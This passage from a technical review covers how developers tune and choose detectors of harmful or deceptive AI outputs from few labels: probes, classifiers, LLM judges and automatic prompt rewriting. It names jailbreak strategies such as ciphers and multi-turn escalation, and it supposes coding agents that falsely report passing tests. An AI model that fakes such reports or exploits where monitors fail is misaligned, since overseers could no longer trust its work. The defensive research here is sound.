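The seven collections record only configurations that a program sampled and scored. They omit the informal tuning of data preparation that Sauer and colleagues warn about, such as choosing which features to keep, how to fill in missing values and how to rescale the inputs. Sauer and colleagues regard tuning these steps as legitimate because the steps can determine whether a model works.

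Trying three transcript lengths and two ways of scaling activations turns 50 logged configurations into as many as 300 candidates. The shares reported by Schneider and colleagues don't cover the extra ones.

Some preprocessing steps, such as subtracting the mean activation or compressing activations into principal components, also require estimates from the data. These estimates should come from the training examples alone. If the developer computes them once on all the labelled outputs and then cross-validates, each validation fold has already influenced the detector. Sauer and colleagues distinguish these steps from those that treat each example separately, such as taking a logarithm, which cannot leak information in this way.

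Other steps change the labels or remove examples. A developer might convert annotators' 1-to-5 ratings into harmful and harmless, and try cut-offs of both 3 and 4. Another might drop borderline outputs because annotators disagreed about them. Both choices can raise the validation score by making the task easier. Sauer and colleagues point out that a step that changes what the model predicts, or for which cases, must also apply when the model is used. Dropping borderline outputs doesn't meet this requirement, because a deployed detector can't skip them.

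### How good are the defaults?

Whether to tune depends on what the developer would use otherwise. A model's tunability is how much its performance improves with tuning compared with its default settings. When tunability is low, as when τ is small in the shrinkage ratio, most differences between validation scores are noise.

On larger datasets, some defaults are poor. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) tested seven ways to choose settings for boosted trees on 59 datasets, using up to 100,000 examples from each. The defaults of LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, often gave very inaccurate models, and accurate tuning typically took more than 100 trials. Every hyperparameter examined could matter. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2019) had found that two XGBoost settings, the learning rate and the type of booster, were by far the most worth tuning.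 If Koster and Sigrist are right, developers of boosted trees can't limit the search to one or two settings without losing accuracy.

Studies with few examples found different results, although they are small and don't concern AI outputs. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026) predicted the results of cutting material with a waterjet. The search tried 60 configurations of each model, with about 16 validation points in each of five folds. Tuning reduced the error of two models with sensitive defaults, gradient boosting by 0.078 mm (about 15%) and a support vector machine by 0.093 mm (about 18%). But it increased the error of a two-stage model, which fits a physical formula and then corrects it, from 0.432 to 0.504 mm.

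The most accurate model in that comparison was a Gaussian process with default settings, which had an error of 0.411 mm. The two models that improved with tuning were still less accurate. A Gaussian process sets its main hyperparameters during training, by maximising the probability it assigns to the training data, so it needs no validation set for them. Where such a method suits the problem, it may make better use of scarce labels than a longer hyperparameter search on a more sensitive method.

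*Memory-Based Malware Detection under Limited Data Conditions* (2026) is closer to safety work, since it trained classifiers to recognise malicious software. With 500 samples, XGBoost did better at its default settings than after tuning. The paper offers two explanations: tuning overfitted the cross-validation folds, and random search covered too little of a very large space. Only the first is overtuning, because the second can happen even with perfectly accurate validation scores if the search leaves out the default settings. A developer can rule out the second problem by making the default the first configuration in the search.

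Tuning can help even on small datasets. *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios* (2025) compared 17 smaller and 20 larger datasets for predicting which parts of a program contain faults, and found that tuning improved performance in both groups. On the smaller datasets, the gain depended more on whether the test data came from the same version of the program or a different one. The gain on one small dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the gain under other conditions.

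Automated machine learning (AutoML) software searches over whole families of models and combines several of them. Knauer and Rodner (2024), in *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers*, compared it with simpler methods on 44 tabular datasets of at most 500 examples each. On most of them, logistic regression with only a penalty on large weights to set did about as well as two leading AutoML systems and two pretrained neural networks. *PMLBmini* (2024), which presents a benchmark suite for small datasets, reports the share as 55%. AutoML did better on the more complex datasets.

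### From 500 examples to a few dozen

Nagler and colleagues avoided extremely small datasets, so their results don't directly cover a developer with 20 harmful and 80 harmless outputs. Their closest setting is a single split of 500 examples, which leaves 100 for validation. Cross-validation would also give the developer 100 validation results for each configuration, but each detector would train on only 80 outputs instead of 400, and the estimate of the true positive rate would still depend on the 20 harmful ones.

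Extending the fitted trend to smaller samples gives only tentative estimates. Going from 5,000 examples to 500 multiplied the odds of overtuning by 1.9, and the increase per halving was steepest at the smallest sizes. The odds at 50 examples would be 1.9 times those at 500 if the average rate continued, or 2.5 times if the steeper rate did. With a single split and accuracy as the metric, the fitted probability of overtuning would rise from 34% to between 50% and 57% for Elastic Net, and from 72% to between 83% and 87% for CatBoost.

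The trend could easily break down before that point, because very small validation sets give coarse scores. A single split of 50 examples leaves 10 for validation, so accuracy can take only 11 values. The search can then replace its best configuration at most ten times, and it can't replace one that gets all 10 right. If a poor configuration does so early, the search may show no overtuning, because it never selected a better one before, even though its test regret is high. With a few dozen labels, the performance lost compared with a sensible default is therefore a more useful measure than the frequency of overtuning.

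That loss depends on how much the configurations truly differ. On 20 harmful outputs, a default that catches 40% and an alternative that catches 80% differ by nearly three standard errors, even if their mistakes are independent, so a short search will probably pick the better one. If the default catches 80% and the alternative 83%, the difference is about a quarter of a standard error, and the search chooses between them almost at random. Many choices in probe building may resemble the second case. For example, Kramár and colleagues gained very little by picking the best of 100 training seeds.

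## Simple and flexible detectors trained on few labels

Some detectors need much more tuning than others. A probe can be as simple as the difference between two averages, or as complex as a small neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Flexible probes can express rules that simple ones can't, but a few dozen labels may be too few to learn those rules or to choose the training settings. In the studies so far, simple probes have mostly done about as well as flexible ones when labels were few. Flexible detectors did better when they fixed a specific weakness of the simple ones, or when they started from a model that had already learned much of the task.

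### Four kinds of probe

Let xₜ be the activation vector of token t at the chosen layer, and let x̄ be the mean of these vectors over a text. Each vector contains d numbers, where d is 4,096 for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

A difference-of-means probe averages x̄ over the harmful training examples to get μ₊, and over the harmless ones to get μ₋. The score of a text is

w · x̄, with w = μ₊ − μ₋

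Regularised logistic regression scores a text by w · x̄ + b, and finds w and b by minimising

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · x̄ᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. The sum penalises wrong or unsure answers, the last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties.

A multilayer probe passes x̄ through one or more layers of simple units first. With one such layer, the score is

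a · max(0, Ax̄ + c) + b

where A has one row per unit and the maximum sets negative values to zero. The score can then depend on combinations of features. For example, the probe could flag a text about explosives only if it also gives instructions.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. Its score is

Σ αₜ(v · xₜ), with αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The vector q sets the weight of each token, and v sets what the token contributes to the score.

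All four need a layer and a threshold, and the first three also need a rule for combining tokens, which is the mean here. The remaining choices differ a lot:

| Probe (d = 4,096) | Fitted numbers | Further choices |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 4,096 | none |
| Logistic regression | 4,097 | type and strength of penalty |
| Multilayer, one layer of 100 units | about 410,000 | number of layers, their width, learning rate, weight penalty, training length, seed |
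| Attention, one set of token weights | 8,192 | number of sets, learning rate, weight penalty, training length, seed |

Developers can rarely search all of these choices. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten settings for each kind of probe they compared. Ten settings covered penalties from very weak to very strong for logistic regression, but the ten for the multilayer probe were a random sample from 225 combinations of depth, width, learning rate and weight penalty.

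### Why the penalty decides what a linear probe learns

Suppose a developer labels 100 texts as harmful or harmless and stacks their mean activations into a matrix X with 100 rows and 4,096 columns. Unless one row is a weighted sum of the others, the weights w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y solve Xw = y for any list of labels y. A linear probe can therefore classify all 100 texts correctly even if the developer assigned the labels by flipping coins, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the probe has learned anything about harm.

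There are also infinitely many such solutions, because the 100 equations leave 3,996 dimensions in which w can change without altering any training score. These changes still alter the scores of new texts. The labels can't show which solution is best, so the penalty determines which one is chosen.

With a very weak penalty, logistic regression approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, which is determined by the few examples nearest the boundary. A very strong penalty keeps the weights so small that every text gets nearly the same predicted probability. All examples in a class then contribute equally to w, so w points in the direction μ₊ − μ₋, as in a difference-of-means probe. Tuning λ means choosing a point between these two extremes.

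If activations vary widely for irrelevant reasons, such as the language of the text, the difference of means, w, can include part of that variation. The standard correction multiplies w by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot. But 100 examples can't determine a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions, so the developer has to regularise the matrix (another setting to choose) or estimate it from thousands of unlabelled texts.

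Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, and adding more of them helps up to a point. If the activations of both classes have total variance V, the expected squared error of μ₊ − μ₋ is

V(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With 5 harmful and 5 harmless examples, this is 0.4V. With 5 harmful and 1,750 harmless ones, it is just over 0.2V. Adding more harmless examples can't reduce it below 0.2V, because the 5 harmful ones alone contribute that much.

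Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers. They fixed all hyperparameters in advance so that they didn't have to reserve any positive examples for validation. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so the spam probes may need fewer examples than a probe for subtle misbehaviour would.

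### Adding options on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues studied the effect of adding a more elaborate kind of probe, trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, to a developer's candidates. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Many of these features seem to match recognisable concepts. If one already represents the concept a developer wants to detect, a probe on SAE features might need very few labels to find it.

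The study covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including some on toxic and hateful text, and used activations from the model Gemma-2-9B. To study scarce data, Kantamneni and colleagues used 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. The ordinary candidate methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a multilayer probe. Each had ten settings, making 50 configurations in total. The SAE probes used either the 16 or the 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

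For each dataset and sample size, the researchers picked the candidate with the best validation AUC and recorded its AUC on a separate test set, which had 1,945 examples on average. They did this once with only the ordinary candidates and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs is the value of adding the SAE probes.

This is a fair test because it includes the performance lost when the wrong probe is chosen. If the researchers had chosen each probe by its test score, adding candidates could never have lowered the result, and even a useless probe would sometimes have raised it by luck. Suppose the best ordinary probe has a true AUC of 0.90 and the new one 0.88, but noise in the validation scores makes the new one score higher a third of the time. Adding the new probe then lowers the average AUC to about 0.893, which is also what a developer would get in practice.

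Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any sample size, although the procedure selected them on up to 40 of the 113 datasets. With full training data, it selected them on 14 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Frequent selection is therefore weak evidence that an option is useful, especially when validation scores are noisy. With three or fewer examples, the researchers had to choose settings by training AUC, and a linear probe can nearly always separate three examples perfectly.

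The result might mean that the SAE probes are worse, or that they are good probes that the procedure selected on the wrong datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues note that having several SAE probes gives more chances of a lucky validation score, which could put them at a disadvantage. But selection noise can't be the whole explanation, because the best SAE probe also did worse on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. It did worse although the researchers had chosen the SAE probes' general design partly on test scores, which should have given the probes a slight advantage.

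They also found that a weak baseline can make an elaborate method look useful. SAE probes that could use features from every token beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. Adding an attention probe, which also uses every token, to the baselines reduced this to 8.7%.

### Gemini: an architecture that fixed a known weakness

The strongest evidence for more elaborate probes comes from Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues gained far more from changing the architecture than from choosing among 100 training seeds. This holds even on their more detailed figures, which put the best architecture's test loss with a typical seed at 0.027 rather than 0.025.

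Validation scores were an imperfect guide to the best seed, even though the labelled sets were far from tiny. The training set had 3,175 prompts, including 1,928 short attacks, and the validation set had 483 attacks and 8,283 harmless prompts. Choosing each seed on the test set would have lowered the loss by about 0.021 on average, and choosing on validation data achieved only about a third of that reduction. For one of the ten architectures, choosing on validation data gave a seed slightly worse than the typical one. Choosing a seed made almost no difference for the linear probe, because its results hardly varied between seeds.

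The linear probe failed mostly because it averaged over tokens. An attack of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only about 0.1% of the mean, so the probe missed nearly all the attacks in very long prompts. Making the probe more flexible was not enough, since an attention probe with a small neural network in front of it, trained on the same short prompts, still missed 88% of these attacks.

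Using the highest score anywhere in the text avoids this dilution but can cause false positives on longer texts, which have more places where a high score can occur by chance. A linear probe that took the highest value of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines the two ideas by taking attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and using the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. In a resampling test that repeated the choice among 100 seeds, it beat the linear probes every time. The improvement therefore depended on a better rule for combining tokens, which the researchers could justify by looking at how the simple probe failed.

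Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also reduced the share of attacks it missed, to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

The comparison may still exaggerate how much worse a linear probe does on ordinary data. When Kramár and colleagues tested their architectures on datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, their linear probe had a median AUC of only 0.814. On the same tasks, the earlier study's logistic regression scored 0.944 and the attention probe scored 0.975. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Most of the gap between the linear and attention probes was therefore due to a badly trained linear probe. The rest may partly reflect that the logistic regression used only the last token.

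In the same study, AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps versions that score well, generated and tested about 2,500 probe architectures. The final architecture had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the probe the researchers had designed themselves, and the resampling test showed no clear difference between them. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement in the search came partly from lucky random seeds. The winning programs also improved less on test data than their validation scores suggested. To reduce this noise, the researchers trained each candidate from several seeds.

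### Retraining part of the monitored model

A developer can also retrain some of the language model's own layers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared this with probes and separate classifiers for detecting requests about biological weapons. They had about 70,000 synthetic training prompts and tested on harmful prompts that included new kinds of disguise and attacks by human testers.

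The probe on mean activations did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which took about 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model. The probe became about as good as a classifier using between 2% and 9% of the main model's compute when it kept the same trained weights but used a moving average of token scores at test time. One of the Gemini probes also changed only how it combined token scores at test time.

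Retraining just the final layer did about as well as a separate classifier with a 25% compute overhead. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain, even with 70,000 examples. Any improvement was smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

These results also show a risk in choosing a detector by its validation loss. The partly retrained models had much higher validation loss than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test data, so a developer comparing them by validation loss would have wrongly rejected the partly retrained ones, which need less compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model underneath helped these detectors generalise to new kinds of prompt, which the validation data did not measure. They caution that none of the attackers targeted these detectors directly, so the results may not hold against attackers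 who do.

With little training data, fitting a probe can be more efficient than fine-tuning a large model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained detectors to recognise conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. To reach a given performance, their probes needed less data than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and about as much as one with 1 billion.

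### Probe families for lie detection

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares simple and structured probes for detecting lies. It adds 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to a benchmark's training data, then tests the probes on four other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows a user's gender. The probes include logistic regression, difference of means, a quadratic probe, Truth2D and INLP. The quadratic probe can use pairs of features. Truth2D reduces the activations to two directions, one for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. INLP repeatedly finds and removes a direction that predicts lying, to see how much information remains.

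Averaging their results over the four test sets gives the following AUCs (and, for Mistral, over two layers):

| Probe | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| INLP | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Truth2D | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The quadratic probe was among the worst on one model and the best on the other, so a developer who tested only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Difference of means did worst on both, which shows that having no settings to tune doesn't guarantee a good direction. Logistic regression is probably a safer default with 1,000 examples. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

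Nearly all these averages are no better than guessing, so the choice of probe was not the main problem. The researchers also trained logistic regression on activations recorded after asking the model whether its last answer was deceptive. On Mistral, this probe averaged 0.41 with the general training data, but 0.93 when they trained it on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The type of probe and the activations were the same, so the difference came from the training examples, and a more flexible probe would have helped much less than a few labelled examples of the right kind of lie.

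### Expanding one example into a thousand

If examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on six strategies for getting a model to answer harmful requests, such as writing a request in a cipher or escalating it over several turns. For each strategy, they gave a language model as few as one successful attack and had it summarise the strategy, then write similar attacks with different harmful requests. This produced 1,000 synthetic attacks per strategy.

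They used the attacks to build several defences, including a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2 (a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters) and logistic regression on text embeddings. With one starting example per strategy, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% for unseen variants of the strategies, such as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher. Logistic regression lost more of its effectiveness on these variants, so the more flexible detector generalised better in this case.

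This result doesn't mean that one can safely fit billions of weights to six examples alone, because Llama Guard had already learned to recognise many harmful requests, and the model that wrote the attacks had already learned ways to vary them. Peng and colleagues found that generating more attacks from each example greatly improved the fine-tuned classifier. They set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and it refused few harmless requests. But the harmless training and test requests came from the same collection, which may partly explain why it refused so few.

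Too much synthetic data can make probes worse. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, adding one synthetic example for each real one raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many examples as the original set, performance fell, particularly when the probes started from very few real ones. Difference-of-means-style probes got much worse, but probes on SAE features kept improving. The researchers suspect overfitting to the generator's style, and found that some of its messages were very similar.

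The results may differ from those of Peng and colleagues because the generators introduced variety in different ways. Their generator had to apply a known attack strategy to many different requests, while the spam generator had to produce new messages from a few examples. The detectors also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which factor mattered more.

When measuring a detector's performance, treat all synthetic variants of one real example as part of the same case. Six real attacks with 1,000 variants each give 6,000 examples, but if the correlation within cases is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 20. Variants of one attack should also stay on the same side of any data split, as should other texts that share a source.

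A few real labels are useful even after training on synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then continued training on real examples from the setting where they would use the probes. Adding 32 real examples, half of them positive, improved performance significantly. With 256 real examples, starting from synthetic data was still better than using the real examples alone, but by a smaller margin.

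### When flexibility pays

When labels are plentiful, a more flexible detector may do only slightly better than a simple one. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.86, and a multilayer probe with about 1.4 million scored 88.20. A developer with 20 harmful outputs couldn't confirm a difference this small, even if the two probes made mostly the same mistakes.

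Flexible pooling also needs enough training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe was best on small training sets, while attention probes needed more data to slightly outperform it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention pooling did consistently worse than a matched linear probe when trained on unbalanced classes. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as what they mean, and rare positive examples give it little information about either. The same architecture came close to the linear probe in the paper's standard single-model tests, so the paper does not treat this result as a general failure of attention.

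With a few dozen labels, the best reasons to choose a more flexible detector are that the simple one has a known failure or that a pretrained classifier already does much of the task. A few examples can be enough to confirm a large failure. The linear Gemini probe missed 99% of long attacks, while the selected probe missed 3%. On three independent long attacks, the linear probe would miss all three about 97% of the time, and the selected probe would catch all three about 91% of the time.

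## Choosing and rewriting a judge's prompt from few examples

A judge has no weights to fit, so developers usually improve it by changing its prompt. They can write a list of prompts in advance and use labelled examples to pick the one whose verdicts best match the labels, or they can have a language model rewrite the prompt based on the judge's mistakes on those examples, often over several rounds. Selection noise affects picking from a list just as it affects choosing between probes. Rewriting carries an extra risk, because the rewriting model sees the individual examples and can build their details into the prompt.

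Much of the evidence comes from tasks other than judging, such as recalling facts and solving arithmetic problems. In the experiments on judges, the judges mostly check whether a claim follows from its evidence, an answer is correct, or a citation is real. The results may not fully apply to judging harm or deception.

### Picking from a list

Zhang's experiment showed that the wording of a prompt can matter a lot. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested four models as judges of whether a bibliography entry accurately describes a real paper, using four versions of the prompt on 150 entries. Changing only the wording changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models barely changed. A few dozen labels are enough to reject a wording that raises the false positive rate by 30 points, but not to choose between wordings that differ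 by only a few points.

Under the uniform bound, adding more candidate prompts adds fairly little risk. A developer choosing among 16 prompts needs about 1,300 labels to be 95% sure that every score lies within 5 points of its true value. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched 4,480 judge configurations, varying the prompt together with other choices such as the model. That is 280 times as many candidates, but the same margin at the same confidence would take only about 2,400 labels. The search saves computation by testing configurations on a few examples and giving more examples only to the promising ones, so a good configuration can drop out early because of an unlucky score.

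With very few labels, it is hard to choose the best prompt even from a short list. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) is the classic demonstration, though its task was not judging. Nine language models completed factual statements, such as where a person was born. The study covered 41 kinds of fact, with up to 16 prompts and five labelled examples for each. To score a prompt, the researchers showed the model four of the examples, measured the probability it gave to the right answer for the fifth, and repeated this until each example had been left out once. They used probability because counting correct answers on only five examples would have produced many ties.

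The prompts chosen in this way closed only 20% to 40% of the gap in accuracy between an average prompt and the best one. The chosen prompt beat an average prompt only about 56% of the time for most of the models, and 50% of the time for the largest, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Choosing a prompt this way also carried a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy, and about one time in 20 the largest model did 40% worse than with an average prompt.

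The figure of 20% to 40% may be slightly too pessimistic, because the researchers identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test questions, about 120 for each kind of fact. Some of that prompt's lead was probably luck, which makes the gap look larger than it was.

Perez and colleagues tried several ways to choose prompts more reliably. Penalising prompts whose scores varied a lot raised the chance that the largest model's chosen prompt would beat the average one only from 50% to 51%. Extra computation helped little beyond a certain point. Using 40 examples instead of 5 didn't help consistently, which is surprising because more labels should reduce selection noise. One possible reason is that the models also saw the extra examples in their prompts, which may have made the wording less important. A judge that receives only instructions might benefit more from additional labels.

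The task in this study closest to judging was deciding whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The researchers chose among three prompts for it, and the results depended heavily on the model. On one dataset, the chance that the chosen prompt beat the average one ranged from 1% to 83% across models. These models all predate the instruction-following training used for current judges, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

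Choosing training settings from a few examples was no easier. Perez and colleagues tested this with ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a language model on small datasets. They used cross-validation on 32 labelled examples to choose among 16 combinations of settings, made up of four stopping points and four values for the share of words hidden from the model during training. Averaged over eight language tasks, the chosen settings scored 73.0, compared with 73.9 for the average settings and 77.2 for the best. The 0.9-point difference from the average is well within the variation between training sets, so cross-validation did about as well as picking at random.

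ADAPET's published score was 77.3, but its developers had chosen its settings with more validation data. Someone with only 32 labels for both training and tuning would have got a much worse result. A preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples.

### How rewriting works, and how it overfits

In automatic rewriting, a model usually reviews the judge's errors, proposes a new prompt and keeps it if the score rises. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, built a tool that uses a variant of this procedure. They split the labelled examples into working, validation and test sets. One model answers the questions using the current prompt. A stronger model, GPT-5, then receives the questions, the first model's answers and the correct answers, and writes a new prompt. From the second round on,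 GPT-5 is also told which examples its last change fixed or broke, including those in the validation set.

The tool runs for at most three rounds. It builds on every rewrite, even if the validation score falls, and normally returns the rewrite with the highest validation accuracy. Once it has produced a rewrite, it never goes back to the original prompt, even though the original may be better than every rewrite.

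Rewriting a judge's prompt can introduce the quirks of single examples. Suppose a developer has 20 false reports and 20 honest ones from coding agents, and uses a judge to detect the false ones. The judge misses a case where the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although the test command had timed out. The rewriting model could add an instruction to check every claim about tests against the log. It could also add an instruction to flag any transcript that contains a timeout, which is a quirk of this case.

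Both instructions catch the missed report, and they get the same score if none of the 20 honest transcripts contains a timeout. If 5% of honest transcripts contain a timeout in normal use, a sample of 20 will include none about 36% of the time. In that case, the timeout rule looks harmless on the labelled examples but raises the false positive rate on new data by up to 5 percentage points.

Each round can add another such rule. A long enough prompt could list one distinguishing detail of each of the 40 transcripts and so fit any set of labels, as a linear probe with thousands of weights can. But a developer can read a prompt, so they are much more likely to notice overfitting in it than in a probe.

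Each round of rewriting also uses far more information than a round of other kinds of adaptive tuning. Participants in a Kaggle competition see one score per submission, while the rewriting model receives every example and its correct label. To measure how much this can inflate a result, Mitra and Mahmud gave their tool the test examples as feedback. Accuracy on those examples reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the tool wasn't given them.

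To guard against copying, they instructed the rewriting model to prefer abstract rules and not to reuse the scenario of any example. They also searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark examples. Sixteen of 19 prompts contained none, and the other three contained only a generic mathematical phrase or an answer template. But the search can't detect paraphrased examples, and it would also miss the rule about timeouts, which copies no text.

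### Rewriting on tasks other than judging

Mitra and Mahmud applied their tool to five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, and protecting private information. The working sets had 25 to 58 examples, the validation sets 14 to 32, and the test sets 30 to 66. In the 17 runs where the tool returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to new data.

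These averages combine very different results. In ten runs on general knowledge questions, the gains were 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on test. In the other seven, they were 15.0 and 8.9 points. Some large gains carried over fully to the test set. On the privacy task, for example, one model gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on test, and the new prompt still gave correct answers on every test example that the old one had got right. In eight of the runs, the researchers returned the last rewrite instead of the one with the best validation score, which may have reduced the average difference between validation and test gains.

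The legal task is the closest to a detector's. A model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay, and the developer has 25 examples for rewriting the prompt and 25 for validation. One model gained 12 points on validation but lost 2 points on the 49 test examples. The other gained 20 points on validation and only 2 on test. For the first model, the new prompt corrected eight test answers and made nine others wrong. Some of these changes were probably random, because models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same.

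A follow-up experiment on the legal task gave worse results. Mitra and Mahmud started ten runs from the same first rewrite and continued each for two more rounds. In five of the runs, they told the rewriting model which examples its last change had fixed or broken. This feedback reduced the number of working-set answers that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but test accuracy still fell by an average of 5.3 points with the feedback and 5.7 points without it. The ten failures aren't independent because the runs shared a starting point, but they show that rewriting a yes-or-no classifier's prompt from 50 labels can make the classifier less accurate.

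*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Singh reimplemented GEPA, a well-known method that rewrites prompts by learning from concrete errors, and gave it 30 arithmetic problems. On 50 test problems, the original prompt scored 62.4% and the rewritten prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. A fixed prompt that explained how to reason about such problems scored 70.0% without using any labels.

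Singh attributes the fall on arithmetic to overfitting, but other details cast doubt on this, so the fall is weak evidence about how badly rewriting overfits. An overfitted prompt should do well on the examples used to write it, yet in one run accuracy on the training problems was only 36.7% after the first round. The paper reports the original prompt's accuracy as about 33% elsewhere, so the figures of 62.4% and 34.0% may come from different conditions. On a second benchmark, of logic problems, the rewritten prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the original.

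Two other rewriting methods in the same study returned the original prompt in every arithmetic run, so they neither helped nor hurt.

### Rewriting a judge's prompt

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) reports the clearest small-sample test on a judging task. The judge was a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that assessed whether evidence supports a claim. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a subject expert. They discussed each claim for two rounds, and fixed rules combined their verdicts into a decision. The rewriting method changed only the prompts for the three roles.

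Ji used 24 examples to develop the prompts, another 30 for selection within the search, and 120 to test the results. Two of the rewritten versions got the same development score:

| Version of the panel's prompts | Correct out of 24 development examples | Correct out of 120 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Rewritten, starting with the sceptic | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
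| Rewritten, starting with the subject expert | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

The two rewrites differed by 8.3 points on new examples, and one was worse than the original prompt. A developer with only the 24 examples would have had no reason to prefer the better rewrite.

The tie may not be due to the small sample alone. On the 120 new examples, the better rewrite was right wherever any other rewrite was, so the two versions disagreed on exactly 10. If the 24 development examples were a random draw with the same rate of disagreement, the two would tie only about 12% of the time. That could have happened by chance, but the search had also used the development examples to write the prompts, which may have raised the worse rewrite's score on them. Even 24 fresh validation examples would have been a better basis for the choice.

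The better rewrite corrected the judge's errors on seven of the 120 new examples and introduced no new ones. This result is uncertain by itself. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.016, but correcting for the seven rewritten versions Ji tested raises it to about 0.11. Repeated runs of the original prompts also differed by about 3.3 points. The rewrite then gained 5.0 points on a second set of 120 examples, with a p-value of 0.031. This is stronger evidence because Ji had already chosen the rewrite on the first set, so picking the best of seven did not inflate the second result.

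The rewrite told the sceptic to accept valid paraphrases and direct inferences, and to reject a claim when evidence was missing instead of abstaining. The original panel had abstained on all seven examples that the rewrite fixed. Ji counted every abstention as an error, so replacing one with a verdict could raise the score but never lower it. The rewrite helped mainly by changing how the panel treated missing evidence under this scoring rule.

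Rewriting the prompt did not make the panel much better at reading evidence. With the original prompt and all seven rewrites, the panel got the same 49 of the 120 examples wrong, and in 40 of these it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. Combining the rewrites would not have helped either, because no other rewrite solved an example that the best one missed.

Kim and colleagues also found that small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of the bibliography entries, and that smaller models still had high false positive rates after prompt optimisation. A few examples may be enough to show a judge which outputs the developer wants flagged, but they are unlikely to give it knowledge or skills it lacks.

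It can be unclear which outputs a detector should flag. For example, people disagree about whether citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts as a hallucinated citation, and Kim and colleagues found that the answer changes which verifier ranks first. If a developer's labels reflect an unstated rule about such cases, a model rewriting the prompt may infer the rule wrongly from one or two examples. The developer can avoid this by writing the rule into the prompt, which uses no labelled examples.

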